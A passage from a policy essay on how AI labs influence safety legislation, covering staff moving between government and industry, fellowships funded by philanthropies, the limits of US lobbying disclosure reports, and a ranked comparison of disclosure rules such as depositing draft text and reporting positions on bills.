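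A background at a lab can also count against a candidate. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the renamed US institute. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department replaced him with Chris Fall, a scientist from Trump's first administration, before Burns had finished joining. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Anthropic was in its dispute with the Pentagon at the time, so politics is a plausible but unconfirmed reason. Fall resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

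The White House recruited from other parts of the industry. Michael Kratsios, who ran its science office when it produced the AI Action Plan, came from Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI labs. The Revolving Door Project criticizes Trump for giving several technology investors part-time government posts or seats on his science council. The venture capitalist David Sacks used his White House post to attack Anthropic and state safety laws, while Christiano had spent years warning about AI catastrophe. People who enter government from the AI industry don't all push regulation in the same direction.

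### Fellows paid for by philanthropies

Some critics see policy fellowships as another form of influence. The best-known programme belongs to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Its first funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on AI safety. According to Horizon's own review, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, its programmes helped more than 150 people move into technology policy over three years.

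A fellow is almost a literal case of Hall and Deardorff's legislative subsidy, because the office gets a trained person without paying the full cost. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act makes this possible by letting outside organisations cover the salaries of people on loan to the government. The office still decides what the fellow works on, but the fellow is in the room when aides discuss a bill, and a lobbyist usually isn't.

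The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found that some fellows worked on policies that matter to the effective altruism movement, whose members often fear an AI catastrophe. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows shouldn't draft legislation that could benefit their backers. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, claimed in 2024 letters to federal agencies that large AI companies were using such staff to advance "their own anti-competitive agenda".

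The most detailed example concerns Benjamin Buchanan, a Georgetown University academic who joined the Biden White House on loan. Government records obtained for Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) support a chain of connections:

1. Open Philanthropy gave $97 million to Buchanan's research centre at Georgetown between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding.
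2. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021.
3. Jason Matheny, the centre's founding director, joined the White House that March and brought in Buchanan, who helped design limits on exporting advanced chips to China.
4. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls.

Each of these connections is real, but together they are weak evidence that Anthropic obtained the export limits. The company's letter came years after Buchanan started work, and officials who worried about China's military had their own reasons to restrict chips. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so the foundation wasn't paying for his White House job. Buchanan said he followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff. The export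 limits also put no safety duties on American labs.

Cruz's charge does not distinguish a foundation's safety goals from its donor's financial interests, which can conflict. A foundation that fears catastrophe may want strict rules for every lab, including one in which its donor has invested. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, worth roughly $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer stood to gain personally from the stake, but the charity would still have more to spend if Anthropic prospered. To show that a fellow served the lab, a critic would need a case in which the fellow's advice helped Anthropic and did little for safety.

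Safety groups also recruit people from government and the labs. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety made Devin Kim, a former leader at xAI, its president, and hired Jeremy Pelter, a former acting Commerce Secretary, to help run its new security institute. Advocates of stricter rules evidently value the same contacts and knowledge as the companies do.

### Limits on jobs after public service

Many governments restrict what officials can do after they leave office. Former US senators may not lobby their old colleagues for two years, but they may join a company and advise it on how to win political fights. The Nation's *Six Months After Leaving Office, Most US Senators Already Land Corporate Boards* found that more than half of one class of retiring senators had taken board seats or jobs connected to lobbying within about six months. Senior SEC officials may not appear before the agency on a client's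 behalf for a year, but they can still offer "behind-the-scenes" advice, as the Project On Government Oversight put it when one enforcement chief joined a law firm.

Sunak's job at Anthropic came with a similar condition. The British committee that reviewed ministers' new jobs advised him not to lobby the UK government on the company's behalf until two years after he left office. The restriction did not prevent him from taking the job, and he had been advising Anthropic for nine months when it expired.

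These limits mostly target access, and they only postpone it. A senator's former chief of staff who waits a year can still call the senator, who may have several years left in office, and Blanes i Vidal's results suggest that clients will pay for the call. A waiting period does less to prevent leniency, because an official can still expect the reward later, and it doesn't address outlook at all. A ban on joining any company the official had dealt with would do more, but it would make it harder for a government testing institute to recruit engineers who hope to return to industry.

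### What can be counted

Public announcements, professional biographies and government records show where many senior people went and when. Former SEC employees who want to appear before the agency soon after leaving must file a statement naming their new employer. These statements give researchers a list to work from, though POGO found that some people may have failed to file. For AI, Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) had to rely on targeted searches, which produced 98 names by 3 August 2026. The researchers defined the AI industry broadly enough to include consultancies and venture capital firms.

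The project searched for Biden officials who had joined the industry, so its list can't show what share of officials did so, or whether AI companies hire more of them than banks or defence contractors do. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* tracked 27 former chief AI officers wherever they went next. It found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers. This design is better for judging how common the revolving door is, but chief AI officers mainly manage their own agencies' use of AI, so the study provides little evidence about people who regulate labs.

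No public record shows when an official began talking to a future employer, what advice a former official gave in private, or which job offers people turned down. The patent study suggests that this missing information matters, because examiners also favoured firms that never hired them. A tracker of job moves would miss officials who treat a lab leniently in the hope of a job but then stay in government.

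No published study has yet linked a staff move to a change in an AI safety rule. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare about a million decisions by people doing the same job, while a researcher studying frontier AI has only a few laws, each the work of dozens of people, and a handful of relevant moves. The labs were also lobbying while they recruited, so a clause that weakened after a former official joined a lab might have weakened anyway. The drafts that could show who changed what, such as those behind SB 53's last amendments, are mostly private.

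Model testing would be a better place than legislation to look for the effects of staff moves, because testers make many similar judgements about several companies. If institutes recorded who tested which model and what they found, a researcher could check whether people who later joined a lab had judged its models more leniently. This has become harder in the United States. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the federal testing centre has stopped publishing its research, and its officials now report informally to the White House.

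## Which disclosure rules would make the influence visible

Outsiders learned much of what they know about the labs' policy requests by luck. *Politico* obtained Anthropic's draft bill, and *TIME* used freedom of information requests to get OpenAI's 2022 paper on the EU AI Act. Such records requests can't be used to get documents from the US Congress, which exempted itself from the Freedom of Information Act, or to get the correspondence of California's lawmakers.

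The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) is the main federal law meant to let the public follow lobbying without relying on leaks. A close reading of one report filed under it shows how much the public can learn.

### Anthropic's report for April to June 2026

A company with its own lobbyists must report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. Anthropic submitted its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter on 20 July, the deadline.

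| Part of the form | What Anthropic reported | What a reader can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Expenses | $1.97 million | how much went to each issue, firm or association |
| General issue areas | seven, including defence, energy and labour | which ones took most of the work |
| Specific issues | 25 entries under computing, 12 of them numbered bills | the company's position, or the change it wanted |
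| Bodies contacted | House, Senate, White House Office, Commerce, Treasury | which members, aides or officials, and when |
| Lobbyists | seven names | who met whom |

The numbered bills cover subjects such as chip exports, children's safety and military AI. The entries closest to frontier safety are much vaguer, for example "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards". The list leaves out the Great American AI Act, which came out as a discussion draft on 4 June. That draft had no bill number, but Anthropic listed another proposal without one, the AI National Security Safeguards Act. So readers can't tell whether the company lobbied on the quarter's most important federal safety proposal.

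The entries for individual bills don't show what Anthropic wanted either. The one for the Chip Security Act reads "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", which a company opposing the bill could also have written.

OpenAI gives even less detail. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists $890,000 in spending and four lobbyists, describes the issues in phrases such as "Artificial intelligence, copyright", and names no bills. OpenAI had supported federal preemption of state AI laws that year, but the report does not show this.

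Vague entries make the filings hard to use for research. Tanglis and O'Grady counted AI lobbyists by searching the filings for keywords. They identified 90% of the AI lobbyists in their 2025 count from filings that mentioned artificial intelligence or a variation of the term. This search can't distinguish people working on safety law from people working on export controls.

The form reveals more about lobbyists' careers. In its first-quarter report, Anthropic (2026) listed the former posts of three new lobbyists. One had been the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, after more than a decade with Senator Patty Murray. Another had been deputy chief of staff to a House member until January 2026, so he joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving Congress. But a company has to disclose these posts only when it first lists a lobbyist, so anyone reading a later report has to find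 the earlier one. Companies also don't always comply. The Government Accountability Office checks a sample of reports every year, and its recent audits suggest that roughly a fifth may leave out a former post.

### What the law lets companies leave out

Most of these omissions are legal. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (2018) requires filers to list the specific issues they lobbied on, with bill numbers "to the maximum extent practicable", and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It doesn't require them to disclose their position, the changes they requested or the names of the officials they contacted. The current requirements, as reproduced by FindLaw, have the same wording.

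A written answer to an official's request for "specific information" doesn't count as a lobbying contact. This exception may well cover Anthropic's draft bill, since Anthropic says that congressional offices asked to see its framework as a bill. Lawyers could argue over whether a 37-page draft is specific information, but the disclosure form would not have revealed the draft either way, because companies don't have to attach what they give lawmakers.

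The law also counts someone as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time for a client on lobbying over three months. Dario Amodei could therefore spend two days a month meeting senators without being named in Anthropic's reports. The company would still have to include the cost of his trips in its total lobbying expenses, according to the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025).

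Requests made through a trade association are harder to trace. The law treats the association as the client, and the association has to identify a member only if the member pays more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and actively takes part in directing it. In one example from the guidance, a member that pays $30,000 a month, attends the annual conference and informally hands over its list of legislative priorities doesn't count as an active participant. A lab could do the same and stay out of the association's filings. The association can usually leave out even an active member if it names that member on a public website.

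The lab does have to include its share of the association's lobbying costs in its own total, along with fees to hired firms. At least two firms registered to lobby for Anthropic in late 2025. Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* took effect on 1 November, and Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid's on 17 December. Each firm also reports its fees as income, so adding them to Anthropic's total counts the same money twice.

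Under the LDA's own definitions, which Anthropic used in the first quarter, the total excludes lobbying of state governments and advertising that urges the public to contact lawmakers. It also excludes super PAC donations, which fall under election law.

Enforcement is weak too. The congressional officers who receive the reports can ask a company to correct one, but they can't write binding rules or impose penalties. They can only refer a case to the US Attorney in Washington.

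### Positions on each bill

The simplest improvement would be to make lobbyists report which side they are on. Several states already do something like this. Montana's reports show whether a lobbyist supported, opposed or wanted to modify an official action, and in Colorado, lobbyists' clients report whether they are supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring a bill, according to *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026) by Reinvent Albany, a New York watchdog group. The group also lists Nebraska and Wisconsin as examples.

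The LDA also doesn't require organisations to break down their lobbying by bill. Wisconsin requires an organisation to report each bill it lobbies on within 15 days of its first contact, and later to estimate the share of its lobbying time spent on each bill that took up at least 10% of that time. If Congress adopted the same rule, readers could estimate how much of Anthropic's $1.97 million went to safety legislation.

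New York doesn't require lobbyists to disclose their positions on bills. Every two months they report which bills they worked on and the person, organisation or legislative body they lobbied. Reinvent Albany's *NY Should Report Lobbyists’ Positions on Bills, Like Other States* (2026) points out that people can look up who lobbied on a bill but not whether they backed it. Companies and other interests spent a record $377 million on lobbying in the state in 2024, according to Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Support S9557 (Mayer) / A9559 (Rajkumar)* (2026).

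A pending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the legislative law* (2026), would make lobbyists disclose their positions. The Senate's ethics committee approved it in the spring, but the legislature had not passed it by May, when watchdog groups jointly urged lawmakers to do so in Reinvent Albany's *Group Memo of Support for S9557 A Mayer A9559 A Rajkumar* (2026). That year's state budget made much smaller changes to lobbying rules, raising the registration fee from $200 to $250 and requiring training every two years, according to State and Federal Communications' *New York State Budget Bill Increases Lobbying Dues* (2026).

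In California's quarterly lobbying reports, a company lists the bills it tried to influence, but it doesn't have to give its position or divide its spending among them. The $200,000 that the San Francisco Public Press linked to Anthropic's work on SB 53 may therefore include spending on other bills. Committee analyses reveal some of these positions, because they list the groups that wrote to support or oppose a bill. That is how the public knows that five trade associations opposed SB 53. But the letters are voluntary, and a company that makes its case only by phone won't appear in the analysis.

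Position reports don't show which changes a company sought, and that matters a lot for AI bills. On SB 1047, a box marked "amending" would have shown that Anthropic wanted changes, but not that it wanted 15 of them or that one would have removed penalties that applied before any harm occurred. Ireland's Regulation of Lobbying Act 2015 goes further by requiring lobbyists to state the result they sought. A company can still answer vaguely, for example by saying it wanted a workable law.

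### Reports of meetings

Canada's Lobbying Act requires lobbyists to report, by the 15th of each month, each arranged conversation they had the previous month with ministers, members of parliament and senior officials, giving the date, the subject and the official's name. A reader of these reports could see, for instance, that a lab met a minister's adviser three times in the month before an amendment.

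Canada's contact reports don't show which side the company took. They name the executive responsible for the filing, who may not have attended the meeting. They also leave out emails, and conversations that an official started about a bill. If Canada's rules applied in Washington, Anthropic could have emailed its draft to every office that asked for one without filing a contact report.

The EU has a lobbying register and also requires many officials to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Companies must generally join the register before they can meet senior officials, and their entries list the EU laws they track, roughly how much they spend on lobbying each year and the associations they belong to. Commissioners and their closest staff have published their meetings with lobbyists since 2014. In 2025 the Commission extended this duty to all its managers and added a requirement to publish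 minutes. Members of the European Parliament must publish theirs too, but the rules for national governments in the Council are much weaker.

These records let researchers count how many of the Commission's AI meetings were with the industry, but they didn't reveal what OpenAI had asked for in its 2022 white paper.

Some US agencies keep better records of lobbying than any legislature. The Federal Communications Commission lets people lobby it privately while it considers most rules, but within two business days they must normally submit a memo that names everyone present and summarises the arguments. Any documents they handed over also go into the docket. The White House budget office publishes a log of its meetings on rules under review, with the attendees' names and the papers they brought. Haeder and Yackee could study lobbying during that review only because the office kept those records.

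Logs of this kind usually begin when an agency opens a formal proceeding, so they omit earlier lobbying like that in the air pollution study. If Congress gives the Commerce Department power to set minimum AI safety standards, as the FRONTIER Act would, the log should start the day the law takes effect.

### Publishing the text

Germany's lobbying register comes closest to showing what companies ask for. Since March 2024, lobbyists there have had to name the law they want to influence and upload any position papers and expert opinions of fundamental importance that they send to parliament or the government. The entry shows which ministry or part of parliament received the paper, though usually not which person. A company has some freedom to decide that a short email proposing an amendment isn't important enough to upload.

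A legislative footprint requires the people who write a law to record who contributed to it. In the European Parliament, the member in charge of a report must attach a list of the outside groups that gave input. Since June 2024, German ministries have had to explain how far lobbyists substantially shaped a government bill. But a footprint depends on officials' memory and honesty. An official who adopted a lab's wording has little reason to disclose it, and a list of fifty contributors doesn't show which of them changed the text.

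Lawmakers could combine these ideas in a rule requiring disclosure of draft text. A registered company or association that gave a legislator, aide or executive official proposed wording for a law would have to upload the document within, say, five working days, along with the date, the office that received it and the name of whoever drafted it. The rule would also have to cover text that officials had asked for, or it would miss cases like Anthropic's.

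Under this rule, researchers could have compared Citigroup's draft with the swaps bill before the House voted on it. They could also check whether anyone had sent Wiener's office the edit that removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections.

### Eight rules applied to four cases

The table treats each rule as if it had applied to the lawmakers or officials involved in the case, including the New York governor's office. The exception is agency logs, which cover only agency rulemaking. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead California's expert group on frontier AI and later joined Anthropic, is a good test case for the last column.

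| Rule | Anthropic's draft bill | RAISE Act chapter amendment | Request through a trade association | Hiring a former official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly report like the LDA's | broad topic and total spending | who lobbied on the bill | the association, rarely the member | federal posts, if the person is a listed lobbyist |
| Position on each bill | nothing, since the draft had no bill number | who supported, opposed or wanted to amend the act | the association's position | nothing |
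| Canadian contact reports | conversations the company asked for | dates and names of officials met | the association's conversations | former posts of listed lobbyists |
| EU register and published meetings | meetings, perhaps with a summary of the request | meetings with senior staff and legislators | the association's meetings and membership | nothing |
| German register | probably the text | important written requests | the association's paper | recent public posts of listed lobbyists |
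| Agency contact log | nothing | nothing | who attended and what they argued | the person's presence at a meeting |
| Legislative footprint | nothing, unless a lawmaker used the draft | who contributed to the new text | the association, and the member if officials knew | nothing |
| Deposit of draft text | the full text and its date | any wording that lobbyists supplied | the text, and the member if it wrote it | nothing |

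Rules that apply only to lobbyists would reveal less about the RAISE Act than about the other three cases. The San Francisco Public Press found that 73 of the 79 letters legislators received about the original bill supported it. A list of positions could therefore have suggested that the bill was in no danger, even though the important changes came out of talks between its sponsors and Governor Hochul's office. Lobbyists may not have written any of the new text, because much of it came from California's law. Only a legislative footprint, or publication of the drafts the two sides exchanged, would have shown how those changes came about.

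Most of the rules would disclose what a trade association does, but not which members influenced it. The deposit rule can reveal a member's role if it requires the association to name the member that wrote the text, but a lab's role stays hidden when it tells the association what it wants and the association's own lawyers do the drafting.

Hiring is largely a separate problem. If Cuéllar became a registered lobbyist, the LDA would reveal his earlier job in the Obama White House, because it covers federal posts from the previous 20 years. It would not reveal his work on the California expert group, the role most relevant to AI safety law. No rule in the table shows when an official began talking to a future employer. Senior federal officials have to tell their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate for a private job, but executive branch agencies don't normally publish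 these notices. Publishing them once the official had taken the job would take little work, and it would let researchers check what official decisions the person made while negotiating.

### Does disclosure change behaviour?

Good evidence on this question is scarce. In *Lobbying Regulations and Political Equality in the American States* (2015), Patrick Flavin found that government policy reflected the opinions of rich and poor citizens more equally in states with stricter lobbying rules. But those states may have been more equal for other reasons, and their rules limited gifts and job moves as well as requiring disclosure.

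*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, suggests that disclosure can backfire. Volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the guess was too high. When these advisers had to reveal their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. An aide who knows that a draft came from Anthropic may likewise fail to correct for the company's interest. If the draft is public, though, other labs and advocacy groups can read it and point out its problems, which gives the aide some protection that the volunteers lacked.

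That is roughly what happened with Anthropic's bill. Soon after the leak, the company promised to revise it. Disclosure had less effect in the Citigroup case, where press coverage changed a few votes but not the outcome. Publicity seems to matter more when a company depends on a reputation for safety, as Anthropic does, or when well-organised opponents are ready to use the information.

The benefit to research is more certain. Political scientists have compiled millions of lobbying positions from the states that publish them, and can use the data to study which groups win. Nobody can do the same for Congress, so studies of federal lobbying mostly rely on spending or interviews.

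### Legal limits and other objections

The First Amendment protects companies' right to petition the government, but courts have accepted a good deal of disclosure. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld an earlier federal lobbying law after interpreting it to cover mainly direct communication with Congress. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. Taylor* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld the requirement to name association members that help direct lobbying, although the association argued that members would stop taking part if their names became public.

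In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors, because the state collected far more than it needed for policing fraud. Courts may apply the same reasoning to a duty to deposit draft text, which would probably survive if it applied only to registered lobbyists, their employers and the wording they proposed. A law that required every citizen to register before emailing a suggested amendment to a senator would be much easier to challenge.

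Disclosure rules that bind legislators raise a different problem, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from having to answer outside Congress for their legislative work. Each chamber can write its own rules, so the House and Senate could avoid this problem by adopting a legislative footprint requirement themselves.

Defenders of private advice worry that disclosure makes it less candid. The best evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, which agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its interest rate meetings after five years. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, found that less experienced members then came better prepared and brought more data, but also became more conformist. The researchers judged that the benefits outweighed the harm.

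Lab engineers might be reluctant to tell a congressional aide about a failed safeguard if the conversation would be published online. This is a good reason for disclosure rules to cover proposed legal wording but exempt technical briefings. A lab could then explain in confidence how someone bypassed its model's safeguards and still be publicly identified as backing the clause it wants Congress to pass.

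Paperwork is a bigger problem for contact reports than for the other rules. Suppose each report takes 20 minutes. A lab that holds 300 meetings a year would spend 100 hours on reports, which it could spread across seven lobbyists. An advocacy group that holds 150 meetings would spend 50 hours, more than a week of work for its only lobbyist. Depositing a draft takes a few minutes, since the document already exists. Congress could limit the burden on small groups by keeping the LDA's exemption for organisations that spend no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying.

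The hardest objection to answer is that lobbying will move to places the rules don't reach. The number of registered federal lobbyists fell from nearly 15,000 in 2007, when Congress tightened the Lobbying Disclosure Act, to around 12,000 six years later, even though reported spending rose. Some people had left the business, but others probably arranged their work to stay below the 20% threshold for registration. Lobbyists could avoid a deposit rule by asking for small changes aloud. A 37-page bill has to be sent in writing, but "make it $500 million" takes a few seconds to say, and an edit that short was among the most important changes to SB 53. A company could also pass its text through a friendly think tank. The rule would therefore have to cover anyone the company pays, whatever their job title, and it would still miss some requests.

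### Which rules reveal most for their cost

Ranked by how much they would reveal about AI safety law for the effort involved, the options come out roughly like this:

1. A duty to deposit draft text. It gives researchers the exact request and its date, which lets them compare it with later drafts, and it costs companies almost nothing.
2. A position on each bill, together with the main change the company wants. This adds a line or two to a report that companies already submit, and it would catch many requests that lobbyists make aloud. It ranks below the deposit rule because companies can answer vaguely.
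3. A legislative footprint that covers governors as well as legislators. It takes more work and relies on officials' honesty, but it is the only option likely to explain a deal like the RAISE Act's. New York could start by publishing each draft of a chapter amendment along with the name of the office that proposed it.
4. Agency contact logs. They record both the people and the arguments, so they would rank first if Commerce were already writing binding AI rules. For now they would reveal little about the labs.
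5. German position papers. They show a company's reasoning as well as its request, but much of their value for this purpose would duplicate the first two rules, and companies decide which papers are important enough to upload.
6. Canadian and European meeting records. They are useful for measuring unequal access, but they create the most paperwork and usually don't show what a company asked for.

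Congress could adopt the first two by amending the LDA, without creating a new agency or register. The amendment should also require companies to list lobbyists' former government posts, including relevant state posts, in every report, so that readers don't have to search old filings for them.
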